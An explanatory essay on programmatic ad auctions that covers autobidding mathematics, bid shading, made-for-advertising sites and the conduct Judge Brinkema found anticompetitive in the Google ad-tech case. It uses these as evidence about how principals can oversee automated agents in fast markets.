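# Real-time ad auctions as evidence about opaque machine-to-machine markets

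## How do machines buy and sell an ad while a page loads?

Real-time bidding is a way of selling advertising space on websites in which software runs a separate auction for each ad every time somebody opens a page. Each auction sells an impression, which is one showing of one ad to one user. Real-time bidding is a form of programmatic advertising, the automated buying and selling of digital ads. It pays for much of the free reading on the open web, meaning sites that sell their space through other companies' advertising technology. Most newspapers sell ads this way because building their own system would cost too much, while the owners of Facebook and Google Search run the whole sale in-house.

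The fullest public description of how these auctions work comes from an antitrust case. The US government and seventeen states sued Google, which owns major tools for both buying and selling ads, and in April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that the company had illegally monopolised two parts of the market. According to her opinion, available on FindLaw as *United States of America, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Google LLC, Defendant*, the whole process often takes "well under half a second" and happens many billions of times a day. A witness from Magnite, which runs an ad exchange, testified that the company has 250 milliseconds to run an auction and holds billions of them an hour. An average display ad sells for well under one cent, so the industry quotes prices per thousand impressions, and the auction prices below are given the same way.

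Nobody approves these purchases one at a time. Advertisers and publishers, whom economists would call principals, hand the decisions to agents, here a mix of firms and software. Delegation at this speed raises the question of whether the principals are still in control, which would require at least that they can find out what their agents did and make them act differently. People would face the same problem in an economy where AI agents did the trading, and the ad market offers more than fifteen years of experience with it.

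### Why firms stopped negotiating

On the early web, ads were sold much as they had been in print. A big brand or its agency negotiated with a publisher's sales team and bought a block of space at a fixed price. Brinkema found several problems with this. Millions of businesses wanted to advertise online but had no staff to negotiate with every site. Publishers could not predict how many visitors they would get, which made it hard to decide how much space to include in a deal, and a lot of space went unsold. Fixed prices also made little use of what both sides knew about individual readers. A maker of running shoes paid as much to reach someone who never runs as to reach a marathon runner.

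The first remedy was the ad network, which signed up advertisers and publishers as members and matched them with each other. Google's had over a million advertisers by 2007. Smaller firms still buy this way, but larger ones wanted more control over where their ads ran and at what price, so they moved to exchanges, which began with Right Media in 2005. *Doubleclick Ad Exchange Auction* (Mansour, Muthukrishnan and Nisan, 2012), by three researchers who helped design Google's exchange, reports that Right Media averaged nine billion transactions a day by September 2009. The paper adds that Google's exchange already handled more transactions than the world's financial exchanges.

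In November 2010, three buying platforms and three selling platforms started a project to standardise the messages between them (Butler, 2016, *OpenRTB API Specification Version 2.5*). The resulting standard, OpenRTB, made it much easier for a bidder to connect to many exchanges.

Automated trading brought real gains, a finding that carries some weight because it comes from a judge who ruled against the market's largest firm. Publishers reached far more buyers, small businesses could advertise on sites that would never have dealt with them directly, and niche pages found advertisers who wanted exactly their readers. Agency staff spent less time on contracts. Direct deals still bring in a significant part of large publishers' ad revenue, though.

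### One impression, step by step

Take a reader who opens a news article with a single ad slot.

1. Code on the page calls the publisher ad server, the publisher's software that makes the final choice of ad. Google's is DFP, which Google now sells together with its exchange under the name Google Ad Manager.
2. The ad server sends a bid request to one or more ad exchanges. An ad exchange is a marketplace that collects bids for an impression and picks the highest; Google's is AdX.
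3. Each exchange sends bid requests of its own to demand-side platforms, which are programs that bid for advertisers, and to the buying side of ad networks. Google Ads, which older documents call AdWords, is a network tool of this kind for smaller advertisers.
4. Each platform checks which of its customers' campaigns fit the impression, works out a price and returns a bid, or declines.
5. Each exchange picks its highest bid and forwards it to the ad server.
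6. The ad server throws out bids below the publisher's minimum, picks a winner and displays the ad. If nothing qualifies, the slot may stay empty.

The bid request is a structured message of labelled fields. Under the OpenRTB standard, it can describe the page, the size of the slot, the device, its location and the person using it, so details about the reader can reach firms they have never heard of. Another field gives the deadline in milliseconds. A sample request from Prebid, an organisation that publishes free auction software, allows 500. Index Exchange requires at least 100, according to its *List of supported OpenRTB bid request fields for sellers*, and may subtract network delay before passing the figure on to bidders. Bidders can therefore have less time to set a price than the original deadline suggests. In AdExchanger's *The Programmatic Auction Is Changing In Real Time*, an executive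 at Yahoo's buying platform described the job as reducing thousands of signals to one bid within milliseconds.

After an auction, an exchange can send a bidder three kinds of message, according to Butler. A win notice reports that the bid succeeded, which the bidder's pricing algorithm needs for its next decisions. A loss notice gives the reason the bid lost. The bidder counts the money as spent only when it receives a billing notice, because some exchanges charge when the ad reaches the device or becomes visible rather than when the auction ends. Google's exchange can include the price in the billing notice as an encrypted string, according to Google's *OpenRTB Integration*.

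Winning an exchange's auction does not guarantee that the ad will run. The ad server may choose a bid from another source, and OpenRTB has a field that shows bidders whether the exchange or an upstream party makes the final decision.

### What the winner pays

Suppose a publisher sets a floor price, the lowest bid it will accept, at $3 and receives bids of $5, $4 and $2.50. The $2.50 bid is rejected. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, $5. In a second-price auction, it pays the next-highest bid, $4. If the publisher raises the floor to $4.50, the second-price winner pays $4.50, while the first-price winner still pays $5. At a floor of $5.50, there is no sale under either rule. Raising the floor can therefore increase the price or prevent a sale, and the publisher has to guess which will happen.

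The two rules call for different bids. In a second-price auction, an advertiser does best to bid exactly what the impression is worth to it, whatever its rivals bid. If the impression is worth $5, bidding $4 saves nothing when the best rival bids $3, because the price is $3 either way. If the best rival bids $4.50, the $4 bid loses an impression that the advertiser could have bought for less than its worth. Bidding $6 changes the outcome only when the best rival bids between $5 and $6, and then the advertiser overpays.

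In a first-price auction, an advertiser gains nothing by bidding its full value, since it would pay $5 for something worth $5. It has to bid less, and how much less depends on what it expects its rivals to bid. In a textbook example, *n* bidders each have a value that is equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $10, and in equilibrium each bids (*n* − 1)/*n* of its value. With four bidders, each bids three quarters of its value. The highest of the four values averages $8, so the seller collects $6 on average. Under the second-price rule, the seller collects the second-highest value, which also averages $6. For any number of bidders, the seller's average revenue under either rule is $10 × (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1).

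That result assumes similar, independent, risk-neutral bidders, and real advertisers are less uniform. Still, it shows that buyers need not pay more under a first-price rule if they know how far to lower their bids. Working that out billions of times a day requires software.

### From the waterfall to header bidding

For years the ad server used a waterfall, offering each impression to one source of demand at a time in ranked order instead of making exchanges compete directly. The first to meet the floor price got the impression. With a floor of $2, if the first exchange offered $2.10, the publisher got $2.10 even if the second would have paid $3.50. Google's exchange, AdX, had a guaranteed place at the front of this queue in DFP. An expert at the trial showed how AdX could therefore take an impression at $1.07 even when two other exchanges were offering $1.10 and $1.08.

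Publishers and rival exchanges responded with header bidding, which asks several exchanges for bids at once. Google's *Header bidding trafficking with the Prebid wrapper* describes it as collecting bids on the publisher's page before the request goes to the ad server. The main open-source tool is Prebid.js. According to Prebid, a script pauses the ad server's code on the page, starts a timer, and gathers bids from the exchanges the publisher has chosen. It then sends the prices to the ad server, which makes the decision. If exchange A offers $2.10, B $3.50 and C $3, the ad server now receives the $3.50 bid. Publishers wanted this because, according to Amazon Ads' guide *header bidding*, higher bidders were "stuck waiting their turn" under the waterfall.

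Large publishers widely adopted header bidding in 2015, and their revenue rose. Google kept AdX out of it. DFP publishers who wanted AdX to compete with the header-bidding winner had to enter the winning price as a floor, so in the example AdX would have had to meet $3.50. In September 2026, the court ordered close integration between Google's products and those of rivals, according to the Department of Justice (2026). The timetable was still in dispute a month later, Rijo (2026) reported in *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*.

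Header bidding also creates a problem for second-price auctions. Suppose exchange A holds bids of $5 and $2, and exchange B holds bids of $3 and $2.90. If each runs a second-price auction and forwards the resulting price, A sends $2 and B sends $2.90. The ad server picks B, and the advertiser who was willing to pay $5 loses to one who offered $3. If both exchanges forward the winner's full bid instead, A wins with $5. This probably helps explain why Index Exchange now accepts only first-price auctions, although second price was the default in the 2016 standard.

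### Where $100 goes

Most of the firms along the way take a share of the advertiser's payment, called their take rate. Brinkema found that ad tech companies typically receive $20 to $40 of every $100 spent on digital advertising. Publisher ad servers charge about 1% to 2% of the revenue from the sale. Exchanges often take 10% to 20%. AdX has charged 20% for more than a decade, while rivals often charged closer to 10%. The opinion contains no typical figure for demand-side platforms, so the 12% in this worked example is an assumption.

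| | Through AdX | Through a cheaper exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser pays | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| Demand-side platform, 12% (assumed) | $12.00 | $12.00 |
| Exchange, 20% or 10% of the remainder | $17.60 | $8.80 |
| Publisher ad server, 1.5% of what is left | $1.06 | $1.19 |
| Publisher receives | $69.34 | $78.01 |

Both totals fall inside the judge's range. AdX and the ad server would together take about $21 even if the buying platform were free, so the total can't be as low as the bottom of the range when money goes through AdX at its standard rate. Some people inside Google had doubts about that rate. One executive wrote, "I don't think there is 20% of value in comparing two bids."

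Each sale is so small that oversight is difficult. At a price of $2 per thousand, $100 buys 50,000 impressions at 0.2 cents each, and the fees on each come to about 0.06 cents in the AdX column. A person who spent one minute checking each purchase would need more than 800 hours to check them all. Any realistic check has to use samples or totals, or be automated too.

### Who acts for whom

The chain runs from the advertiser through an agency, a demand-side platform, the exchange and the ad server to the publisher. Each party works from a different part of the record.

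| Party | Acts for | What reaches it in the ordinary course |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser | Itself | Its own sales and spending, plus reports from its agents |
| Agency | Advertiser | Campaign settings and results in each buying platform |
| Demand-side platform | Advertiser or agency | Bid requests, its own bids, and win, billing and loss notices |
| Ad exchange | Buyers and sellers | The bids that buying tools submit, and the floor |
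| Publisher ad server | Publisher | The best bid from each exchange, and the publisher's direct deals |
| Publisher | Itself | Its own traffic, plus reports on sales and revenue |

The advertiser takes part in the auction only through a bidder that acts for it. OpenRTB calls the advertiser a "seat", meaning the owner of the budget, and the notices about wins, charges and losses go to the bidder. What the advertiser learns depends on what the platform and the agency pass along. AdExchanger points out that proof that the ads worked comes later, from other systems. Not every advertiser minds this arrangement. An agency executive told AdExchanger that clients worry less about the number of intermediaries than about results and "whether they can trust the data behind it."

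The publisher also sees only part of the transaction. An exchange forwards only its highest bid, so the publisher does not learn from the auction what the losing bids in that exchange were, or how much the advertiser paid before the buying platform took its fee.

Even the auctioneer has only partial information. Mansour and colleagues give an example from the second-price era. One ad network has two advertisers, who bid $10 and $8, and a second network has one, who bids $5. Each network submits only its top bid, so the exchange receives $10 and $5 and sells the impression to the first network for $5. That network can then charge its advertiser $8, the price that a second-price auction among all three advertisers would have set, and keep the $3 difference. The advertiser cannot tell this from an honest auction, and the publisher cannot tell that it has lost $3.

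Google's designers considered showing advertisers the price of every impression, but decided against it because it would have alienated the networks, whose business the exchange needed. Instead, they let a network submit its second-highest bid voluntarily. In the example, a network that did so would pay $8, and one that did not would go on paying $5. They calculated that if advertisers spread themselves at random over *k* equally attractive networks, a winning network that hides its second bid costs the publisher at most 1/*k* of the revenue from that sale, or 10% with ten networks. This bound depends on the random spread, and the designers left open what happens when advertisers favour some networks over others. A network that attracts most of the advertisers will much more often hold both of the top bids.

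Longer chains of companies are harder to trace. An executive at the exchange OpenX told AdExchanger that in some cases up to 72 companies had handled an impression before it reached a buyer. Bid requests can now include a list of the firms that took part in selling or reselling the impression, and Index Exchange requires any such list to include a flag showing whether it is complete. The list covers only firms on the selling side, and those firms supply it themselves.

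One company can fill several of the roles in the table. The Trade Desk, a large demand-side platform, works only for buyers. Google bids for advertisers through Google Ads and its own demand-side platform, runs the auction in AdX, and makes the publisher's final choice in DFP. DFP served 91% of open-web display impressions worldwide in 2022, by the estimate that Brinkema accepted. For a great many impressions, Google has therefore been the buyer's agent, the auctioneer and the seller's agent at once.

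## What does an advertiser hand over to a bidding algorithm?

An advertiser that uses autobidding hands over the choice of how much to bid for each impression. It gives the software a goal, a budget and usually a required return, and the software works out the bids. A typical instruction is to get as many purchases as possible for $1,000, at no more than $5 each. Autobidding handled more than 80% of online ad traffic by 2020, according to a figure quoted in *Efficiency of the Generalized Second-Price Auction for Value Maximizers* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023).

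An autobidder typically maximises value within the limits that the advertiser sets on spending, whereas economists usually assume that a buyer maximises profit, meaning value minus payment. One reason for the difference is that advertisers often struggle to put a money value on a click or a sign-up, as Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024) note in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by researchers at Google. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* gives another reason. The firm that bids for an advertiser may want to spend as much of the advertiser's money as it can, so the advertiser fixes a budget in advance and judges the firm on the return.

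### From a goal to a bid

Let *v* be the value of an impression, *p* its price, and *x* equal 1 if the software buys it and 0 if not. With a budget *B* and a required return *t*, the software has to maximise total value, Σ*vx*, while keeping total spending within the budget, Σ*px* ≤ *B*, and total value at least *t* times spending, Σ*vx* ≥ *t*Σ*px*.

The standard method turns each limit into a penalty. Let *l* be the penalty on each dollar of spending and *m* the penalty on each dollar by which value falls short of the required return. A limit that does not bind has a penalty, or multiplier, of zero. The software then maximises

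Σ*vx* + *l*(*B* − Σ*px*) + *m*(Σ*vx* − *t*Σ*px*).

Collecting the terms for a single impression gives *x*[(1 + *m*)*v* − (*l* + *mt*)*p*]. The purchase helps if the bracket is positive, which means that the price must be below *v*(1 + *m*)/(*l* + *mt*). In a second-price auction the highest rival bid sets the price, whatever the winner itself bid. The software can therefore bid exactly that threshold:

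*b* = *v*(1 + *m*)/(*l* + *mt*).

The algorithm wins exactly the impressions that cost less than its bid. Once it has the multipliers, it can price each impression with one multiplication, which is fast enough for a real-time auction.

Suppose an online shop could buy six lots of a thousand impressions. Each lot would bring in $6 of sales, and the highest rival bids for them are $1, $2, $3, $4, $5 and $7. The shop asks for $2 of sales per dollar spent on ads, so *t* = 2. Its goods cost half their sale price.

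| Lots bought | Spending | Sales | Return | Profit after goods and ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $6 | 6.0 | $2 |
| 2 | $3 | $12 | 4.0 | $3 |
| 3 | $6 | $18 | 3.0 | $3 |
| 4 | $10 | $24 | 2.4 | $2 |
| 5 | $15 | $30 | 2.0 | $0 |
| 6 | $22 | $36 | 1.6 | −$4 |

With plenty of budget, the budget multiplier *l* is zero, and *m* = 1 gives a bid of $6 × 2/2 = $6. This bid wins the first five lots and meets the return target exactly. If the shop has only $10, it can afford four lots. Their return is 2.4, which is above the target, so *m* drops to zero. Setting *l* to 4/3 then gives a bid of $4.50, which wins those four lots.

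The target applies to the average, so cheap lots can offset expensive ones. The fifth lot costs $5 and brings in $6 of sales, of which the shop keeps $3 before paying for the ad, so the shop loses $2 on it. As the last column shows, after five lots the software has followed its instructions and the shop has made no profit. A target of 4 would have stopped the software after two lots, with a $3 profit, but the shop would have needed to know its rivals' bids to choose that target.

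### Correcting the bid through the day

The right multipliers depend on auctions that have not happened yet, so the software starts with a guess and adjusts it. Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Guide for Pacing Budget and ROS Constraints*, describe a common type of controller and simulate it with the day cut into 144 periods of ten minutes. With a required return of *t*, the updates after each period are

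new *l* = *l* × exp(−*η*(*r* − spending)) and new *m* = *m* × exp(−*α*(value − *t* × spending)),

where *r* is the budget per period, and *η* and *α* set how fast the controller reacts.

Suppose the budget is $1,440 a day, or $10 a period, and only the budget constraint binds. With *l* starting at 1 and *η* set to 0.02, an impression worth $6 gets a bid of $6. If the software spends $15 in the first period, *l* rises to about 1.11 and the bid falls to $5.43. Spending $12 in the second period lowers the bid to $5.22. If competition then increases and the software wins less, spending only $8, the bid rises back to $5.43. The return multiplier works the same way. Each period that misses the target raises *m*, which moves the bid towards *v*/*t*, the level at which each purchase would meet the target.

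Firms often run separate controllers for the budget and the return target, because budget pacing is the older product and outside companies built return targets on top of it. Campaigns can then miss their return target even when both controllers work as designed. Balseiro and colleagues simulated 10,000 campaigns using models fitted to real auctions. A single controller handling both limits met the return target in 62% of campaigns. When one controller set a bid and passed it to the other to lower, only 11% of campaigns met the target. Running the two side by side and using the lower bid raised the share to 49%.

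When an advertiser has a small budget and a broad audience, a slight adjustment to the multiplier can also change spending sharply. *Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing (2025)* describes how this makes control of spending unstable.

### Bidding below value

Most display auctions now use the first-price rule, under which the threshold bid would leave the winner with no gain. The software still uses the multipliers to scale the impression's value, but then bids below the scaled figure, a practice called bid shading. It chooses the bid *b* that maximises (*v* − *b*) times the chance that *b* wins, where *v* is now the scaled value.

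Suppose the impression is worth $10, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between $2 and $10. A bid of $6 wins half the time and gains $4 when it does, for an average of $2. A bid of $9 wins seven times in eight but gains only $1, so it averages 88 cents. A bid of $4 averages $1.50. The best bid is $6, halfway between the lowest possible rival bid and the impression's value.

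Real rival bids don't follow such a neat pattern, so the software has to estimate the chance of winning. In *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization*, Pan, Kitts and colleagues (2020) describe doing this at Verizon Media with a statistical model that used details such as the page, device and hour. They trained it on a week of auctions at a time, typically more than a billion bid requests. They report that shading cut the price per impression to about 55% of what unshaded bids would have cost.

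Some exchanges also offered to shade bids for buyers, although exchanges earn more when prices are high. Pan and colleagues tried one such service and found that it mostly bid around 90% of value, a reduction they considered too cautious. Low bids have several possible causes, though. Rawat (2026) warns in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* that ordinary budget pacing can look like collusion among learning bidders.

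### When every bidder is an algorithm

In a second-price auction among profit-seeking bidders, the impression goes to the bidder who values it most. When the bidders are autobidders, it can go to another bidder, for the same reason that the shop bought its fifth lot.

Suppose two advertisers each require at least $1 of value per dollar spent and have ample budgets. One impression is worth $10 to advertiser A and nothing to B. Another is worth $1 to A and $10 to B. The best split gives each advertiser the impression it values more, for a total value of $20. But A gets the first impression free because B doesn't want it, so A can overpay by up to $10 elsewhere and still meet its target. Its software can multiply every value by 25, bid $25 for the second impression, and win it at B's bid of $10. A then meets its target, having paid $10 for $11 of value. B could only win the second impression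 by paying $25 for something worth $10. Neither can do better by changing only its own bids, so this is an equilibrium, with a total value of $11.

Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta showed in 2019 that the best possible total value is at most twice the total value in the worst equilibrium. Economists call the ratio of the two the price of anarchy. Deng and colleagues give a short argument for a simple case in which the required return is 1 and nobody bids below value. In each auction, either the advertiser who values the impression most wins it, or the winner pays at least what it is worth to that advertiser. Total value plus total payments must therefore be at least as large as the best possible value, as in the example, where $11 + $10 is more than $20. Since the return targets keep payments no higher than value, value alone must be at least half of the best possible value.

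Later results depend a good deal on the setting:

- First-price auctions have the same bound of 2 when advertisers set only return targets, according to the survey by Aggarwal and colleagues.
- In the generalised second-price auctions that sell ranked ad slots, Deng and colleagues found that the worst case can lose almost everything, though only in markets they consider unlikely. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping (2026)* gets back to 2 for its own definition of equilibrium.
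- *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies (2026)* proves a bound of *e*/(*e* − 1), about 1.58, for its model of pacing. At least 63% of the possible value then survives.

Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) write in *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* that a guarantee of half the value is "hardly reassuring" in an industry with more than $1 trillion of yearly spending. They also show that it is NP-hard to tell whether a second-price market has an equilibrium even slightly better than that, so no fast method can work for every market unless P equals NP. This result concerns the hardest cases, and ordinary markets may be easier. Still, an overseer who could see every value and every bid might have no practical way to steer the bidders to a better outcome. The bidders may also never settle down. The survey describes a market with just three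 simple bidders whose multipliers can cycle forever, although other work finds that some common controllers preserve half the value even without settling.

An auctioneer can raise the guarantee if it can estimate what the impressions are worth to each advertiser. If each estimate is between 80% and 100% of the true value, suitable floor prices and bid adjustments raise the guarantee to 90%. Advertisers would have to trust the auctioneer not to use the same estimates to charge them more.

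All of these results take *v* as given, so a market could score perfectly on this measure even if every advertiser in it were buying the wrong thing.

### Cheap, viewable impressions

Sales are rare and often happen days after an ad, so many advertisers give the algorithm a goal that is easier to count. A common one is to buy viewable impressions, meaning ads that had a chance to be seen on the screen, at the lowest possible price.

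Here is how that goes wrong, with invented numbers. A news site charges $6 per thousand impressions, of which 60% are viewable. A second site charges $2, and 80% are viewable. A thousand viewable impressions cost $10 on the news site and $2.50 on the second site, so the software buys from the second. But if a million impressions on each site lead to twelve sales from the news site and one from the second, a sale costs $500 on the news site and $2,000, four times as much, on the second.

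"Made for advertising" (MFA) sites exploit this gap. HispanicAd's *Gaming The Metrics* says they combine inoffensive content, very low prices, layouts that keep ads on screen, and videos that never stop playing. Few people visit these sites on purpose, so the owners buy visitors with clickbait ads elsewhere and profit by earning more from showing them ads than they cost to attract. The visitors can be real people, so a filter for fake traffic may not catch them. The law firm Reed Smith, which helped draft a large study of the market for the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), a US trade body, advises advertisers to check regularly how much they spend on MFA sites by comparing their records of individual ad impressions with an up-to-date list of such sites.

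This goal came from the people using the software. The first part of that work, the ANA's *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023), found that agencies' performance payments often depended on how much money they saved the client. One agency consultant said of an exchange that charged 20% more, "I will just cut it out because it's more expensive."

The study found that MFA sites took 15% of spending, and its successors have tracked the share since.

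| Data | MFA share of spending | Advertisers supplying data |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 study | 15% (21% of impressions) | 21 |
| First benchmark, June 2024 | 4% | 11 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.39% | 21 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.4% | 35 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.1% | 66 |

The 2024 figure comes from AdExchanger's *The ANA Says Advertisers Are Spending Way Less On MFA*, and the third-quarter figure comes from the ANA (2025). The last two come from the ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), which warns that low-quality AI-generated sites are a growing part of the problem. For the second quarter of 2026, Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) reports only a broader measure. By that measure, 45.1% of spending went to impressions that were measurable, viewable, free of fraud and not on MFA sites.

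The drop is probably real, but smaller than the table suggests. The figures come from different groups of advertisers, all willing to share their records. The mix of ads has also changed. Internet-connected television, which the 2023 study left out, made up 47.5% of spending in the first quarter of 2026, and websites only 42.3%. If all the MFA spending was on websites, 1.1% of the total is about 2.6% of web spending. The ANA's numbers are also slightly inconsistent. It announced in 2025 that the share had halved between the second and third quarters, but later put the whole year between 0.4% and 0.6%. AdExchanger reports that the measurement firm DoubleVerify saw MFA impressions rise by 19% in 2023.

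The share fell because people checked where the ads had run. They obtained log-level data, which records each impression, matched it against lists of MFA sites, and publicised the result. Advertisers then cut back. A goal of cheap viewable impressions would not have made the bidding software stop buying from those sites.

Forrester's *Adtech Is Losing The Plot On Made-For-Arbitrage (MFA) Sites* argues that bidding algorithms most likely keep buying ad space on MFA sites because it pays off. Integral Ad Science's *Defining MFA and Ad Clutter sites* reports that conversion rates were 174% higher on quality sites, or 2.74 times as high. An MFA impression would still be the better buy if it cost less than about 36% as much as one on a quality site. Both arguments hold only if the ads caused the conversions.

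### Whether the ads caused the sales

A conversion is a purchase or sign-up that a measurement system credits to an ad because the buyer saw or clicked it first. Some of those people would have bought anyway. Software that maximises credited conversions can therefore report excellent results by showing ads to people who are already about to buy. The dependable way to test how much difference the ads make is to withhold them from a random group and compare that group's conversion rate with everyone else's.

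In the best-known test, eBay stopped buying ads on some search engines in 2012 for queries that contained its own name. Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis reported in 2015 that nearly all the lost clicks came back through the free search results, so eBay had been paying mostly for visitors who would have come anyway.

More recently, Brett Gordon, Robert Moakler and Florian Zettelmeyer (2023) took 663 randomised experiments on Facebook and checked whether statistical methods could recover the same answers without the random groups. They had more than 5,000 facts about each user, far more than an advertiser would have. For outcomes close to a purchase, ads raised conversions by 5% in the median experiment, but the median estimate from the better of the two methods was 24%. These studies covered search and social media ads, so the sizes may differ for banners on the open web, but the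 difficulty of separating an ad's effect from its targeting remains.

Even large experiments can give imprecise estimates of what advertising earns. Randall Lewis and Justin Rao (2015) analysed 25 large advertising experiments, mostly with millions of customers each. Purchases vary so much from person to person that the typical estimate of the return on investment had a confidence interval more than 100 percentage points wide. A small firm has fewer customers to test on, so it has little hope of checking its bidding software this way.

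### What the advertiser can still see and set

Google's Performance Max, launched in 2021, is one of the most extensive forms of delegation. The advertiser supplies a budget, a conversion goal, an optional target for cost or return, and some text, images and video. Google's software decides whom to reach, what to bid, how to combine the material, and whether the ad runs on Search, on YouTube, in Gmail or on other companies' sites. Google therefore decides how much of the budget goes to its own properties.

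In the early years, advertisers saw overall results but very little about what each channel had contributed, and they had few ways to keep their ads away from unwanted searches. In 2025, Google added results by channel and let advertisers block search terms for a whole campaign themselves. Advertisers can now notice when too much money is going to one channel, but they still cannot look up the predicted value and multipliers behind a particular bid.

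Advertisers still have good reason to hand over the bidding. No person could price an impression in the time available, and a fixed bid would ignore most of the differences between impressions. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that autobidding performs better because it predicts the result of each impression and adjusts as conditions change. It also spares small businesses from setting thousands of bids by hand. Aggarwal and colleagues work for a company that sells such tools, but the shading results, which came from a firm bidding on advertisers' behalf, also support using them.

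The formula would work equally well with a better *v*. An advertiser large enough to run experiments can estimate what share of its credited conversions the ads caused and reduce *v* by that proportion. If the ads caused only a fifth of them, a $50 sale should enter the formula as $10.

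## Can the auctioneer change the auction without the bidders noticing?

Advertisers who use bidding software have to trust that the auction follows its stated rules. In a second-price auction, the software can bid the full value of an impression to the advertiser, because another bidder's bid should set the price. Neither the software nor the advertiser has access to that bid. The advertiser can see only what it bid, whether it won and how much it owes, so an auctioneer can change a great deal while those three facts still look normal. Google changed its auctions many times over about a decade and disclosed only some of the changes.

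### Cheating with an innocent explanation

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, consider an auctioneer who communicates with each bidder privately. They call a departure from the rules "safe" if what each bidder observes could also have happened in an honest auction. Suppose the two highest bids in a second-price auction are $100 and $60. The honest price is $60, but the auctioneer can charge $99 because the winner can't rule out that somebody else bid $99. An auction is credible if no safe departure would earn the auctioneer more than following the rules, so the second-price auction is not credible.

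In a first-price auction, the auctioneer can't gain by secretly departing from the rules. The winner is supposed to pay its own bid, so it would notice any other price. The auctioneer could sell to a lower bidder without the highest bidder finding out, but it would earn less by doing so.

Akbarpour and Li prove that an auction that maximizes the seller's revenue can't combine speed, credibility and an incentive to bid honestly, at least when bidders are similar and independent and only the winner pays. A second-price auction is quick, since everybody bids once, and bidders do best to bid their true value, but it isn't credible. A first-price auction is quick and credible, but bidders have to guess how far below their true value to bid. An ascending auction, in which the price rises until one bidder is left, rewards honest bidding and is credible, because an auctioneer who invents bids risks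 driving away the last real bidder. But it takes many rounds, and an ad exchange has only a fraction of a second to run each auction.

Cryptography offers a possible solution. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) summarises work on "deferred-revelation" auctions, in which bidders commit to sealed bids before anyone opens them. Under certain assumptions about bidders' values, these auctions are credible, reward honest bidding and earn the seller as much as possible. But they need an extra round of messages, which is hard to fit into the short time bidders have.

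Real auctioneers have overcharged bidders. Akbarpour and Li cite one in Connecticut who confessed to charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot. They also quote a 2017 report by the trade publication Digiday on ad exchanges that raised the floor price after the bids had arrived. If the bids are $10 and $5, adding a $9 floor raises the price from $5 to $9. Digiday noted that publishers and buyers could not tell who was cheating them unless they compared their data. According to *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021), bidders who expect cheating may stay away or bid as if the auction were first-price, even if no cheating occurs.

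This theory assumes the auctioneer wants the highest price for the item on sale. Google also represented many of the buyers and competed with other exchanges, so it could have had reasons to prefer a lower bid.

### Bidding first and bidding last

First Look gave AdX its place at the front of the waterfall. In the trial example, where AdX won at $1.07, the publisher lost only three cents. According to Judge Brinkema's opinion in *United States of America, et al. v. Google LLC*, AdX also bid in real time while the other exchanges had to set a fixed price in advance, a second handicap that could cost the publisher more.

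Suppose half of a site's readers are worth $2 to advertisers and the other half 20 cents. A rival exchange can't tell them apart, so it offers the average, $1.10. If the publisher's floor is $1, AdX can take the $2 readers for little more than $1 and leave the rival paying $1.10 for readers worth 20 cents. Once the rival realizes this, it has to cut its offer, and AdX faces even less competition.

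Google argued that First Look raised publishers' revenue. Brinkema accepted that AdX's real-time bids had raised revenue substantially, but she treated those bids as separate from AdX's priority over other exchanges. She found First Look anticompetitive but noted that the same design might have been permissible for a company without monopoly power.

Header bidding removed this advantage but created another, known as Last Look. AdX received the winning header bid as a floor price, so it could bid just enough to win. In Brinkema's example, an AdX advertiser is willing to pay $1.50 and the best outside bid is $1. AdX wins with a bid of $1.01, and the publisher gets 49 cents less than it would have from a bid of $1.50. The 49 cents is an upper limit on the publisher's loss, since an advertiser in a sealed first-price auction would normally bid less than the most it would pay.

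Publishers found a partial defence in overstating their header bids. In an internal presentation from September 2019, Google staff gave the example of a $2 header bid that becomes the floor in AdX, where the two highest bids are $4 and $1. The $4 bidder wins and pays $2. If the publisher reports the header bid as $3, the same bidder pays $3. The risk is that if the highest AdX bid were only $2.50, it would fall below the inflated floor, and the publisher would get only $2 from the header bid. Google staff called such inflated floors "unfair for Google". They also reported a test in which removing Last Look cut AdX's web revenue by 9.6%, which is a fair indication of its value to Google.

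Google argued that publishers could choose not to ask AdX for a bid. Brinkema called this a Hobson's choice, because large publishers needed the advertisers who came through AdX. She found Last Look anticompetitive as well.

### Fees and floors that follow the bidder

Google could also change who won by changing its fee. Under sell-side dynamic revenue share, AdX took less than its usual 20% on impressions where rivals had bid high, and more where they had bid low. Brinkema gives 15% and 25% as typical fees. In the invented example below, an AdX advertiser bids $1.20 for each of two impressions and pays its bid if it wins. A rival exchange offers the publisher $1 for the first and 80 cents for the second, after its fees.

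| | Flat 20% fee | Varying fee |
|---|---|---|
| First impression | Rival wins, publisher gets $1.00 | AdX takes 15% and wins, publisher gets $1.02 |
| Second impression | AdX wins, publisher gets $0.96 | AdX takes 25% and wins, publisher gets $0.90 |
| Publisher's total | $1.96 | $1.92 |
| AdX's fees | $0.24 | $0.48 |
| AdX's average fee | 20% | 20% |

AdX doubles its fees, the rival loses its only sale, and the publisher earns four cents less. A publisher that checked the average fee would still find the 20% it expected.

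Google argued that varying the fee produced sales that would not otherwise have happened, which can be true. If the first impression has a floor of $1 and no rival bidder, a 20% fee leaves the publisher 96 cents and the impression goes unsold, while a 15% fee leaves $1.02 and it sells. But Brinkema considered the argument a pretext, because the main purpose was to outbid other exchanges with the help of Last Look. A Google engineer had called the practice "just yet another way for AdX to exploit the last look advantage." Varying the fee is part of the conduct for which she held Google liable.

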